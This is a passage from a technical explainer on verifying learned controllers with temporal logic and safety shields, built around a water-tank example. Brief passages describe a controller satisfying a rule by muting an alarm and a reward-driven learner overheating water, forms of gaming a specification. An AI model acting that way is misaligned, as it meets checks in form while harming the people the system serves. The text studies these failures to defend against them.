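LTL also cannot express "the operator can always still shut the system down." The formula F off is too strong because it requires that a shutdown actually happen. No other formula works either, because removing traces from a system can never make a true LTL formula false. For example, if the operator can shut a system down at any step or leave it running forever, disconnecting the switch leaves only the trace that runs forever. That trace was already one of the system's traces, so every formula that was true before is still true, although a shutdown is now impossible.

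Other logics cover this and two further kinds of requirement:

| Requirement | Logic | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| A shutdown is always still possible. | Computation tree logic (CTL) | AG EF off |
| The chance of an overflow within a day is at most one in a million. | Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) | P≤0.000001 [F≤86400 overflow] |
| The level stays below 100 litres for the next minute, and by a known margin. | Signal temporal logic (STL) | G[0,60] (level < 100) |

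In CTL, AG means "at every step of every continuation" and EF means "at some step of some continuation". The formula in the table is weaker than it may seem, because the continuation that leads to a shutdown may occur only if the controller acts in a way that allows it.

PCTL attaches a limit to a probability, whereas the truth of an LTL formula does not depend on how likely a trace is.

STL applies to continuous signals and adds time intervals to the operators. It gives each trace a number as well as a verdict, as *Finding Needles in Haystack* (2023) explains. For the formula above, the number is the smallest value of 100 − level during the minute. A run that peaks at 82 litres scores 18, one that peaks at 99.5 scores 0.5, and one that would need 103 litres of space scores −3.

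Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, describes the same limits in TLA+, a specification language widely used for concurrent software. His example of a hyperproperty is that a phone never uses more power in energy-saving mode than in normal mode. Refuting this requires comparing two runs, one in each mode. Wayne also points out that no formal method helps with a concept nobody can formalise, so nobody can prove that an app recognises birds without a mathematical definition of a bird.

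### Formulas that are true for the wrong reason

"Whenever the alarm sounds, close the valve" does have an LTL formula. If the valve gets one second to react, it is:

```
G(alarm → X close)
```

Suppose the alarm sounds above 99 litres and the tank has the shield described earlier, which never lets the level rise above 99. In this model the alarm never sounds, so the left side of the implication is false at every step and the formula is vacuously true. The model checker reports success, but it would also report success for G(alarm → X open), so the proof does not show how the valve reacts to the alarm.

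Here the result may be harmless, since the alarm is only a backup. But the alarm could also be silent because someone typed 990 instead of 99, or because it is missing from the model. And if the controller can mute the alarm, it can satisfy the formula by muting it.

*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) credits the first formal definition of vacuity to Beatty and Bryant, who in 1994 described the case where the left side of an implication never becomes true. If the left side is "alarm", an engineer can detect this by running the model checker on G ¬alarm. In 2001 Ilan Beer and colleagues extended the idea to any part of a formula, calling a formula vacuous if replacing one of its parts with anything else would not change the result.

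A tool only has to try the most demanding replacement. For the alarm, it replaces X close with "false", which gives G(alarm → false). This formula is true only if the alarm never sounds. If the model satisfies even this, then X close made no difference. The whole check takes at most about as much work as checking the formula once for each of its parts. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), it is now a standard step in commercial model checkers.

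The replacement test's warnings still need human judgement. *Robust Vacuity* shows that the result of such a test can change when the model is altered in a way that should not matter. The test also finds only formulas that are too easy for the model to satisfy, so a formula with the wrong deadline, for example, may pass.

An impossible assumption is worse, because it makes every formula provable. If an engineer's tank model requires that households always draw at least a litre per second but also that they sometimes draw nothing, the model has no traces, so it satisfies every formula. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from mathematics. A language model had to translate a deliberately wrong step, "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45), into the language of the proof checker Lean. The translation declared x to be a natural number. No natural number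 satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false conclusion became provable.

### How often people misread and miswrite LTL

LTL has only a few operators, but people who know them still make many mistakes. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began their research at Brown University after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made an error while introducing LTL, and neither he nor the audience noticed. They first had 90 students write and answer questions, then used the most revealing ones to test three more groups:

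| Group | Wrong when explaining a formula in English | Wrong when writing a formula from English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who reasoned aloud | 24% | 47% |

The questions were simple and involved, for example, a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Most of the researchers worked in formal methods, and all had experience with LTL. Each answered only two of the writing questions.

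The most common mistake in writing was to leave out a G. Without its G, the tank's closing rule is:

```
(open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)
```

This applies only at step 0. If the valve starts closed, the left side is false, so the valve may switch every second forever.

People also misread "until". About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 thought x U y could hold even if y never happens. Others wrote G red U ¬red to describe a light that stays on until it goes off. But G red means the light stays on forever, so this formula is true only if the light is off at the start.

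In a follow-up study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues collected more than 3,000 answers in five surveys. Writing formulas was again the hardest task. Students who had attended lectures on both versions of LTL got 21 to 25% of their formulas wrong, and newcomers got 63 to 66% wrong. Specialists surveyed at a symposium on finite-trace logic got 34% wrong. The groups answered different questions, so their error rates cannot be used to rank them, but even specialists made mistakes. On finite traces, people often overlooked that a formula can require a minimum number of steps. The same oversight caused the false alarm in the tank's short log in the first section.

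### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A formula can also be correct but incomplete. The tank's specification does not mention temperature, so a controller that scalds the tenants can still satisfy it.

Training can make such an outcome more likely. If electricity is cheap at night and the reward depends on the heating bill, a learner that also controls the heater may end up heating the water as much as possible before morning.

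To add G(temperature < 50), the engineer needs a temperature sensor in the tank and an environment model that describes how quickly the heater warms the water, because a shield must switch off the heater before the water reaches the limit. The engineer then has to compute a new shield.

A model checker cannot find this omission because it has only the formula and the model. An engineer can sometimes find such omissions by changing the model on purpose. If the model is altered so that the heater never switches off and every formula still holds, the specification evidently doesn't restrict the heater. But this works only for things that are in the model, and the tank's model contains no heater.

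### Formulas written by language models

Language models can translate English into logic in seconds, which makes specifications much easier to write. Their output is usually valid syntax, so a verification tool will accept it, but it may not have the intended meaning.

A frequently quoted range of 24.8 to 34.2% semantic correctness comes from *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026). Both numbers originate in *Planetarium*, a benchmark by Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024). It tests descriptions of planning tasks, such as stacking blocks, in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which specifies a starting situation and a goal. It does not test LTL. When GPT-4o was given no examples, 96.1% of its descriptions were syntactically valid and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the intended task. The 34.2% is the result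 for a smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, after additional training on the same kind of data as the benchmark.

So the range consists of two scores for two old models, and many of the errors were mundane. The models kept adding object types, which are common in published PDDL but did not exist in these tasks, and scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored those types. The more lasting result is that almost 70% of GPT-4o's descriptions had a solution and were still wrong, so they would have passed the usual test of whether a planner can solve the task.

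Research on LTL itself has found the same gap, though its size varies greatly. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) and *LTLGuard* (2026) present systems that combine a language model with automatic checks. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six general-purpose models on 15 requirements from real software documents, with five attempts each.

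| Study | System | Valid syntax | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five examples | 79.8% | 15.4% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | The paper's own system | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-7B alone | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-7B with all checks | 92.8% | 38.5% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | GPT 5-mini | over 99% (all six models) | 63% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | GPT 5.2 | over 99% (all six models) | 83% |

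The studies used different requirements, so the rows are not directly comparable. The newest models they tested date from late 2025, and current models probably do better.

Automatic checks are much better at catching errors in syntax than errors in meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* also tested whether its formulas were satisfiable and non-trivial, and 86.2% passed every check. Only 27.8% were correct, so at least 58% of the formulas passed every check but were wrong.

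Newcomb and Ochoa classified the errors in their 450 formulas. Only two were errors of syntax, whereas 32 formulas left out part of the requirement and 23 could be true even when the system violated it. One requirement permitted a manual override except under two emergency conditions, and GPT 5-mini translated it roughly as:

```
G((automatic ∧ ¬emergency1 ∧ ¬emergency2) → X override_permitted)
```

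This formula requires that the override be permitted in normal operation. In an emergency its left side is false, so the formula also allows the override then, which the requirement was meant to prevent.

*Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common error models made on security requirements was giving a temporal operator the wrong scope. For example, (G alarm) → close looks much like G(alarm → close) but applies only if the alarm sounds forever. The models did considerably better when they completed a Python program that builds the formula than when they wrote the formula directly.

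Even a perfect translator could not resolve every ambiguity in a requirement. For example, "Close the valve when the alarm sounds" does not specify whether the valve must close in the same second, in the next one or at some later time, and only the person who wrote the requirement can decide that.

### Checking a formula against what its author wanted

One way to settle such questions is to show the author example traces instead of formulas. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, by Prasad, Austen and colleagues, presents PICK, a tool that collects several candidate formulas, searches for traces that satisfy some but not others, and has the author accept or reject each trace. Finding a trace that satisfies φ but not ψ is a familiar satisfiability problem, since the trace only has to satisfy φ ∧ ¬ψ.

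Suppose there are four candidates for the alarm rule. In each trace below, the alarm sounds only at step 3, and once the valve has closed, it stays closed:

| The valve closes at | G(alarm → close) | G(alarm → X close) | G(alarm → F close) | alarm → X close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| step 3 | true | true | true | true |
| step 4 | false | true | true | true |
| step 10 | false | false | true | true |
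| never | false | false | false | true |

An author who accepts the trace with step 4 and rejects the two below it has chosen the second formula without having to read it. PICK normally removes a candidate only after two votes against it, in case the author makes a mistake.

Prasad and colleagues tested the method most thoroughly on regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, with 50 people in each group. On one problem, 22% of those who only saw a list of candidates chose correctly, compared with 60 to 72% of those who judged examples. On another, where all the candidates were wrong, 26% noticed this from the list, compared with 66 to 70% of those who used PICK. On the other two problems, the improvement was smaller and mostly not statistically significant. For LTL, they report that novices using PICK did as well as people with training in the field.

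The method works only if the candidates differ in the right way. PICK can therefore add mutations, which are altered versions of a formula that reproduce mistakes researchers have already catalogued, such as a missing G. Mutations do not help with the scalding water, because none of the candidates mentions temperature, so no trace shows it and the author cannot reject a trace in which the water is too hot.

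Another safeguard is to have two people formalise the same requirement separately, then use a tool to search for a trace that satisfies one formula but not the other. This catches slips, but it misses errors that both people make. Using several language models instead has the same weakness. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, only 17% of the formulas for the override requirement were right, and four of the six models failed in all five attempts, so a majority vote would have confirmed the wrong formula. A language model can't simply act as the judge either. Tolmach and Klaus cite research on program specifications in which such judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

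The remaining check is human review, but people also tend to approve too much. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some familiar with formal methods, whether sets of STL formulas would keep a player safe in a simple game of capture-the-flag and let it complete its task. They were right 45% of the time on average. Their bias towards approval made them better at recognising valid specifications and worse at catching invalid ones.

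Domain experts are probably more useful reviewing the list of requirements and the example traces than reviewing formulas. A heating engineer may not be able to read G(temperature < 50), but would object to a trace in which the tank stays at 40 °C for a week. *Legionella* bacteria multiply at that temperature, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive advises storing hot water at 60 °C or above. The formula prevents scalding, but it also rules out the recommended storage temperature. The usual solution is to store the water hot and mix it with cold water before it reaches the tap, which requires a second valve and a different specification.

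## What must be true of the environment, the sensors and the code?

A shield's theorem also depends on conditions outside the formula. The water level must change only in ways the environment model allows, the gauge must measure the actual level, and the program that controls the valve must behave like the verified shield. If any of these conditions fails, the tank can overflow even though the formula and the proof are correct.

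### An environment outside the model

A safety proof holds only if the environment model includes every behaviour that can occur in the real environment. The tank's model assumes that an open valve raises the level by at most 2 litres per second. The shield therefore allows the valve to open at 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow would raise the level to at most 99 litres (93 + 3×2 = 99).

Suppose repairs to the water main increase the maximum inflow to 2.5 litres per second. If the valve opens at 93 litres and nobody draws water, the level reaches 95.5 litres after one second, 98 after two and 100.5 after three. The three-second rule keeps the valve open throughout, and the tank overflows. The theorem still holds, because the controller wins the safety game whenever the environment behaves in a way the model excludes.

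A more cautious model prevents this. If the model assumes that the level can rise by at most r litres per second, the shield can let the valve open at levels up to 99 − 3r litres. For r = 2.5 the limit is 91.5 litres, and for r = 10 it is 69. A shield still exists for r = 30, but the valve can open only at 9 litres or below. The engineer has to weigh the risk that the model is wrong against the freedom the learner needs.

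Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the model can stay small because it needs only the details that matter for safety. For the tank, the assumptions about water are just a few flow limits, which are easy to measure.

### Time, delays and people who adapt

LTL formulas express time in steps rather than seconds. The tank's three-second rule lasts three seconds only because the controller takes one step per second. If an engineer installs a controller that takes ten steps per second and keeps the formula, the rule protects the valve for only 0.3 seconds.

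The formula also does not cover the moments between steps. This is harmless for the tank if the flow limits hold at every instant, because the level then cannot rise more than 2 litres between samples. The gap matters more for fast-moving objects. In their analysis of ACAS Xu, Bak and Tran checked once per second whether two aircraft were within 500 feet of each other. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a closing speed of 2,000 feet per second are within that distance for only half a second, so they could collide between two checks. A proof about sampled states needs a separate bound on how far the system can move between samples.

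Delays cause a similar problem. Suppose the valve takes one second to respond to a command. At 97 litres, the shield lets the learner keep the valve open, because the level will be at most 99 a second later. At 99 litres the shield commands "close", but water flows in for another second and the level reaches 101. The engineer can fix this by including the pending command in the state of the game, so that the new shield commands "close" as soon as the level passes 95 litres. Sensor readings can also arrive late, and Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues computed shields for that case in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023).

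People may also react to the controller. The safety game covers any reaction within the model's limits, but not reactions that exceed them. If the tenants get used to plentiful hot water and add a second bathroom, they may draw 2 litres per second instead of 1. The shield would still allow the valve to close at 4 litres. The tank would then be empty after two seconds, while the valve must stay closed for another second.

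### Sensors that misread the level

In the proof, the labelling function takes the actual state as input, but a deployed shield has only measurements. The proof therefore applies to the real tank only if, wherever safety depends on a proposition, the measurements give it the same truth value as the actual state does.

Suppose the gauge reads 2 litres low. At a true level of 95 litres it shows 93, so the shield lets the valve open. Over the next three seconds the readings rise to 95, 97 and 99, while the true level rises to 97, 99 and 101. The tank overflows, but every reading is below 100 and every rise fits the environment model, so an engineer who examined only the log would find no violation of the formula or of the model's assumptions.

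If the engineer knows the largest possible error, the shield can allow for it by permitting only actions that are safe at every level the reading might represent. With an error of up to 2 litres, the valve can open only at readings of 91 or below. A shield exists even with an error of up to 45 litres, but it leaves the learner almost no choice, because the valve must open at readings below 47 and must stay closed above 48.

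### When a neural network supplies the proposition

A manufacturer can state the tolerance of a gauge, and an engineer can check it against a measured volume of water. There is usually no such tolerance for a network that reads camera images. Consider a car with the rule

```
G(pedestrian_ahead → X brake)
```

in which a network decides whether "pedestrian_ahead" is true. If the network misses a pedestrian, the left side of the implication is false. The recorded trace satisfies the formula while the car drives on.

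A verifier cannot rule out that the network will miss a pedestrian, because "pedestrian" has no mathematical definition. It can prove that small changes to a correctly labelled image do not change the label, but that proof does not cover an image of a different person on a different street. Consecutive frames also look alike, so a network that misses someone in one frame is likely to miss the same person in the next.

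### TaxiNet and the probability of a wrong label

One way to deal with this is to measure how often the network is wrong and include the errors in the model. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) did so in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, a case study of an experimental system that guides aircraft along taxiways. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off. Their method replaces the camera and the network with a table of probabilities:

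1. Divide the aircraft's true positions and headings into a small number of classes.
2. Run the network on a representative set of images and count how often it reports each class for each true class. These counts form a confusion matrix.
3. Convert the counts into probabilities and combine them with a model of the controller and the aircraft's motion.
4. Use a probabilistic model checker to calculate the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

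The probabilities come from a limited number of images, so the researchers calculated confidence intervals for the results. They also analysed the network to build a run-time guard that filters out images the network is likely to get wrong, which made the modelled system safer.

A small error rate per image can become a large risk over a whole run. Suppose the tank's owner replaces the gauge with a camera and a network that labels each image "room" below 93 litres and "full" above. In 1,000 test images of a tank above 93 litres, the network wrongly labels 10 (1%) as "room". If the tank stays at 95 litres for a minute and the learner requests "open" every second, the chance of at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. With 10 errors in 1,000 images, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.5% to 1.8%, so the chance of at least one wrong label in that minute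 could be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds.

The calculation assumes that errors on different images are independent. Suppose the engineer requires three "room" labels in a row before the valve may open. At a 1% error rate, the probability that three given images are all wrong is one in a million if the errors are independent, but still close to 1% if every error comes from steam that stays on the lens for minutes. The test images also have to resemble the ones the camera will take in use. A confusion matrix measured in clear weather is poor evidence of the error rates in fog.

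### Contracts and shields for uncertain labels

*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) describes how to separate the safety proof from the testing of the perception network. A perception contract specifies which estimates the perception system may return for each true state. The engineer proves that the controller is safe with any perception system that satisfies the contract, then tests how reliably the actual network satisfies it. For the tank, the contract could be that the estimate is within 2 litres of the true level. The shield that opens the valve only at readings up to 91 is safe under this contract. A wider contract is easier for the network to satisfy but makes the safety proof harder or impossible.

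*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, which also studies an aircraft on a taxiway, builds the uncertainty into the shield. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a network's single estimate with a set of estimates. Labelled examples determine how large the sets must be to contain the true state with a chosen probability. The shield allows an action only if it is safe for every state in the set. The sets can be larger when the network's estimate is less certain, so the shield need not always allow for the largest error.

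The guarantee is now a probability for each decision. If each set has a 99.9% chance of containing the tank's true level, a shield that runs once per second will get a set that misses it about 86 times a day. Most of these misses would be harmless, for instance because the tank is half full. But the 99.9% is an average over inputs like the labelled examples, so the misses may cluster in rare conditions such as a steamed-up lens.

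### From the verified shield to the running program

The proof in the second section concerns a game with 602 states, but a compiled program controls the valve. An engineer can compare the two here because the program has few enough cases to test every one. Larger systems have too many cases for this, so the model may not match the code.

Tolmach and Klaus describe how the team behind the SysMoBench benchmark asked Claude for a formal model of the code that keeps copies of Etcd, a distributed database, consistent. Etcd uses the Raft protocol, and Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Such specifications from leading language models scored almost 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real program. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into a model by fixed rules.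 An easier check is to run the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results, though finding no differences this way does not prove that there are none.

The program must also run on time. If each step of the tank's controller takes 1.2 seconds instead of one, a valve that opens at 93 litres stays open for 3.6 seconds and the level can reach 100.2 litres. And every command must pass through the shield. If a technician's maintenance app can send "open" directly to the valve, the shield cannot block the command.

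Such gaps have caused real bugs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three verified systems and found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects a system to its surroundings, such as the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. The proofs depended on all of these parts being correct.

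This is the trusted base, which consists of everything that must work correctly for a proof to apply but that nobody has proved. For software, it usually includes the specification, the proof checker and a model of the hardware. Whether it also includes the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, depends on the method:

- **Prove the source code and trust the compiler.** *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) takes this approach to SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. It also trusts two programs that translate the Rust code into the language of the proof checker Lean. Side channels, such as secrets leaking through the time a calculation takes, are outside the proofs.
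- **Prove the compiler too.** *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents moved CompCert, a verified compiler for the language C, to Lean in six weeks. Its theorem guarantees that if the source program cannot go wrong, the compiled program does only what the source program permits. The trusted base still includes the preprocessor and the linker, which run before and after the verified part.
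- **Prove the compiled program directly.** The compiler then no longer matters, because the proof concerns its output.

### Proofs about compiled code in 2026

Until recently, proofs about machine code took too much expert labour for most software. AI systems now write most of these proofs, and the proof checker rejects any that contain an error. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues' *AlphaProof Code* (November 2026) presents Google DeepMind's proofs about libsignal, the code behind the Signal messenger. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) describes a proof for x86, the processor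 family in most desktop computers. *SafeJIT* (2026) presents a verified JavaScript engine, which translates programs into machine code while they run.

| Project | What the proof establishes | What it still trusts or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 test programs for the libraries exit without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. | Models of a RISC-V processor and Linux; inputs of 64 MB or more |
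| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Signal's handshake and message encryption have several secrecy and authentication properties. | About 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics |
| Leip | Every run of a small program that reaches its main function ends in a specified way. | A model of one specific processor; a kernel that never refuses memory; no outside interference |
| *SafeJIT* | The engine never crashes. | The RISC-V model, the program loader and Lean's checker |

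The input limit for the 123 libraries comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Leip quotes Anthropic's remark that most people run these libraries on other processors and with a different version of the standard C library. The proofs therefore cover different binaries from the ones on most computers. Leip's x86 theorem is closer to common practice, but it allows the program to crash before it reaches its main function.

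The Signal proofs cover crashes and other properties, such as forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the project took four weeks and found no new vulnerabilities. When the researchers tried older versions with known flaws, the system identified the flaws and could not verify those versions. Nobody has to read the roughly 6.5 million lines of proof that the agents wrote, but someone has to make sure that the 26,000 trusted lines are right. The result applies to a small program built from libsignal for messages between two people, not to the whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

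Proving that a shield's program never crashes is useful but not enough, because the program could still open the valve at 95 litres. *SafeJIT* explains that it proves only safety from crashes because attackers need to violate that property and because stating it does not require a formal definition of JavaScript. For a shield, the proof must also show that the program sends only commands that the winning region allows, whatever the input. Proving this for a shield as small as the tank's would probably be much easier than the Signal proofs.

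Trusted assumptions can also be stronger or weaker. *SafeJIT* assumes that almost every request to the operating system may fail with any error, so its theorem, unlike Leip's, still applies when memory runs out. As with the water main, a more pessimistic model makes the proof harder and the guarantee broader.

Trusted components do contain bugs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports proofs about the kernel of xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. The project found 11 bugs in xv6, one in Sail's model of the RISC-V processor, and one in the software that exports Sail models to Lean. *SafeJIT* lists both the processor model and the export software in its trusted base. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes random tests of a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The tests found a buffer overflow in Lean's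 runtime, the supporting code that verified programs need in order to run.

The xv6 proofs cover only safety properties, so they do not show that every process keeps making progress. A shield on such a system could have correct code and still miss its one-second deadline because the kernel never schedules it.

### Detecting a failed assumption

An engineer who cannot prove an assumption about the environment can check it during operation. For the tank, a runtime monitor compares each reading with the previous one and raises an alarm if the level rises by more than 2 litres in a second. This works because the flow limit is a safety property. For a liveness assumption such as "the inflow exceeds the outflow again and again", the monitor can only check whether the event happens within a set deadline. The monitor also relies on the gauge, so it would miss the constant error of 2 litres described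 above.

Even a correct alarm can come too late. If the inflow rises to 2.5 litres per second just as the valve opens at 93 litres, the monitor detects this one second later, at 95.5 litres. Keeping the valve open for the remaining two seconds of the three-second rule can make the tank overflow, but closing it at once breaks the rule. From this point, no controller can guarantee the whole specification, so the engineer has to decide beforehand which part to give up. Here the three-second rule is the easy choice, because a little extra wear does less harm than a flood.

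A larger surge removes even that choice. Suppose the valve is open at 97 litres, which the shield allows, and 3.5 litres flow in during the next second. The first reading that shows the assumption was broken is 100.5 litres, and by then the tank has already overflowed.

One remedy is to set a lower limit for the alarm than for the shield. If the engineer computes the shield for rises of up to 3 litres per second but sets the alarm at 2, the theorem still holds when a surge of 2.5 litres triggers the alarm. The drawback is that the valve can open only at 90 litres or below.

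### Safe modes and repaired specifications

After an alarm, the system can switch to a simple controller that engineers trust more than the learned one. Georgescu and colleagues trace shielding back to this arrangement, known as the simplex architecture. But a safe mode needs a state in which the system can wait, and no valve setting keeps the tank safe forever. If the valve closes at 95.5 litres and stays closed, the households can drain the tank to 1 litre in about a minute and a half. That may be long enough for a second controller to take over, but not for a technician to arrive. An overflow pipe protects better against flooding because it needs no gauge or software and works for any inflow up to its capacity.

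The specification repair that Georgescu and colleagues propose aims to restore a guarantee while the system is in use. One of their examples is a pump in a mine, with two requirements:

```
G(highwater → X pump)
G(methane → X ¬pump)
```

The pump must run when the water is high, and it must stay off when methane is present, because the pump could ignite the gas. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two formulas require opposite commands for the next step, and the original shield's behaviour is undefined.

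A program called the environment checker detects the violation and pauses the agent. The repair then proceeds in stages:

1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened. In the mine, it has to allow high water and methane at the same time.
2. A synthesis tool checks whether any controller can still meet the requirements. If so, it computes a new shield.
3. If not, the tool produces a strategy with which the environment defeats every controller. The learning program uses this strategy to weaken the requirements, and the tool computes a shield for the result.

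For the mine, weakening the assumption is not enough, since no controller can turn the pump on and off at the same time. One repair requires the pump to run only when the water is high and there is no methane. This avoids an explosion but may let the mine flood. Another lets the pump run despite the methane if the water is high, which avoids a flood but may cause an explosion. Both repairs are logically consistent, so an engineer should decide in advance which requirements the program may weaken.

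Georgescu and colleagues tested the method in simulations of the mine pump and the Atari game Seaquest, and reported full compliance with the specifications and near-optimal rewards. In a real mine, the water keeps rising while the agent is paused and the program computes a repair, so the pump needs a safe setting for that time. The weakened assumptions are based on the violations seen so far, and a later violation could exceed them. For example, if the repaired tank model allowed for an inflow of 2.5 litres per second because that was the largest surge on record, a later surge of 2.8 would break the new assumption too.

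## What guarantee is left when the environment is random or known only from data?

Every limit on the inflow, however generous, rules out some surge that could happen. An engineer can instead include all surges in the model and state how likely they are. The model then includes surges that no controller can handle, so it is often impossible to prove that the safety constraint always holds.

Suppose that each second brings a one-in-a-million chance of a surge that floods the tank whatever the valve does. The probability that the tank gets through a day without overflowing is 0.999999^86,400, or about 92%. It falls to about 7% for a 30-day month and about 2 in 100 trillion for a year. The probability that the tank never overflows is the limit of these numbers, which is zero.

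The result is the same whenever the chance of a violation at each step stays above some fixed positive number. Reed and Lahijanian (2024) point out in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* that a system with unbounded noise, such as normally distributed noise, also has probability zero of staying inside any bounded region forever. But a robot that can park in a harmless place may have a good chance of staying safe forever, because the risk ends once it has parked.

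No worst-case shield exists for the tank with surges, because the environment can win the safety game with a single surge. A proof can still show that the formula holds with probability at least p, either for a limited time or, where the risk dies out, forever.

Randomness can make liveness easier to guarantee. In the worst case, no controller can guarantee that a tank with 10 litres eventually holds more than 50, because inflow and outflow may match forever. But suppose that while the valve is open, there is always at least a 1% chance that the level rises by half a litre in the next second. Then holding the valve open takes the level past 50 litres with probability 1. The flows could still match forever, but the probability of this is zero.

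### Computing the probability

The probability that a formula holds in an MDP depends on the controller's actions, so it has a definite value only once a policy fixes them. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) sets out the standard calculation for safety formulas. It uses the same product as model checking, with the MDP as the system model, so each step in the product has the same probability as the corresponding step in the MDP. The probability that the formula holds is 1 minus the probability of ever reaching the automaton's error state.

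The risk is 1 in the error state. In any other state it is the average risk of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. Choosing the action with the smallest average in each state gives the lowest risk that any controller can achieve.

Suppose measurements show that an open valve raises the tank's level by 1 litre per second with probability 0.9 and by 2 litres with probability 0.1, independently in each second. The controller opens the valve at 94 litres, one litre above the worst-case shield's limit, and the three-second rule then keeps it open for three seconds. Let v(level, k) be the probability that the level passes 99 litres when the valve must stay open for k more seconds. Working backwards:

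```
v(97, 1) = 0                                   (97 + 2 = 99)
v(98, 1) = 0.1                                 (98 + 2 = 100)
v(95, 2) = 0.9·v(96, 1) + 0.1·v(97, 1) = 0
v(96, 2) = 0.9·v(97, 1) + 0.1·v(98, 1) = 0.01
v(94, 3) = 0.9·v(95, 2) + 0.1·v(96, 2) = 0.001
```

Opening the valve at 94 litres is therefore safe with probability 0.999. The same calculation gives a risk of 2.8% at 95 litres and 27.1% at 96. The worst-case shield blocks opening the valve at all three levels because it does not account for how likely a violation is. The automaton supplies k by recording how long the valve has been open. Without that record, the risk at 96 litres would have no single value.

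### Safe steps and safe runs

If each of 1,000 steps is safe with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the probability that all are safe is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. So a controller that opens the valve at 94 litres on 1,000 occasions will probably flood the tank at least once.

A safety probability such as 99.9% means little until we know whether it covers a step, a day or a whole run. To keep all of 1,000 steps safe with 99% probability, the risk per step must average about one in 100,000. The engineer can add up the risks even if the steps are not independent, because the chance of at least one violation is never more than the sum of the risks at each step.

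For a run with no end, any constant risk per step adds up to infinity, so the allowed risk has to shrink. Goodall and Belardinelli give an example of a budget for step t that adds up to a chosen total ε:

```
ε_t = 6ε / (π²·(t + 1)²)
```

With a total risk of 1%, this allows a risk of 0.6% at the first step and about six in a billion at the thousandth, so late in the run the controller has almost as little freedom as under a worst-case shield.

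### Shields that allow some risk

Nils Jansen, Bettina Könighofer and colleagues proposed probabilistic shields in 2020. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. The shield blocks a proposed action if the lowest risk achievable after it is more than a chosen factor times the lowest risk achievable from the current state. If the factor is 2, an action may at most double the lowest achievable risk.

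If the lowest achievable risk is zero, doubling it still gives zero, so the shield blocks every risky action, as a worst-case shield does. This happens in the tank at 94 litres, where leaving the valve closed carries no risk.

The more serious problem is that the rule applies to each step separately and does not limit the total risk over a run. Heck and colleagues give an example with three stages. The last has an unavoidable 10% risk of failure, and each of the first two offers a harmless action and one with a 10% risk. Taking one risky action raises the total risk from 10% to 19%, which is less than double, so the shield allows it at both stages. An agent that takes both fails with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. To keep the total within a 20% limit, the shield must allow the second risky action only if the agent did not take the first, so it needs a record of earlier steps.

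Alshiekh and colleagues proved that worst-case shields are correct and interfere minimally, but a probabilistic shield cannot have both properties, even with memory. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct an MDP in which no shield keeps every controller within the limit and also leaves every acceptable controller alone.

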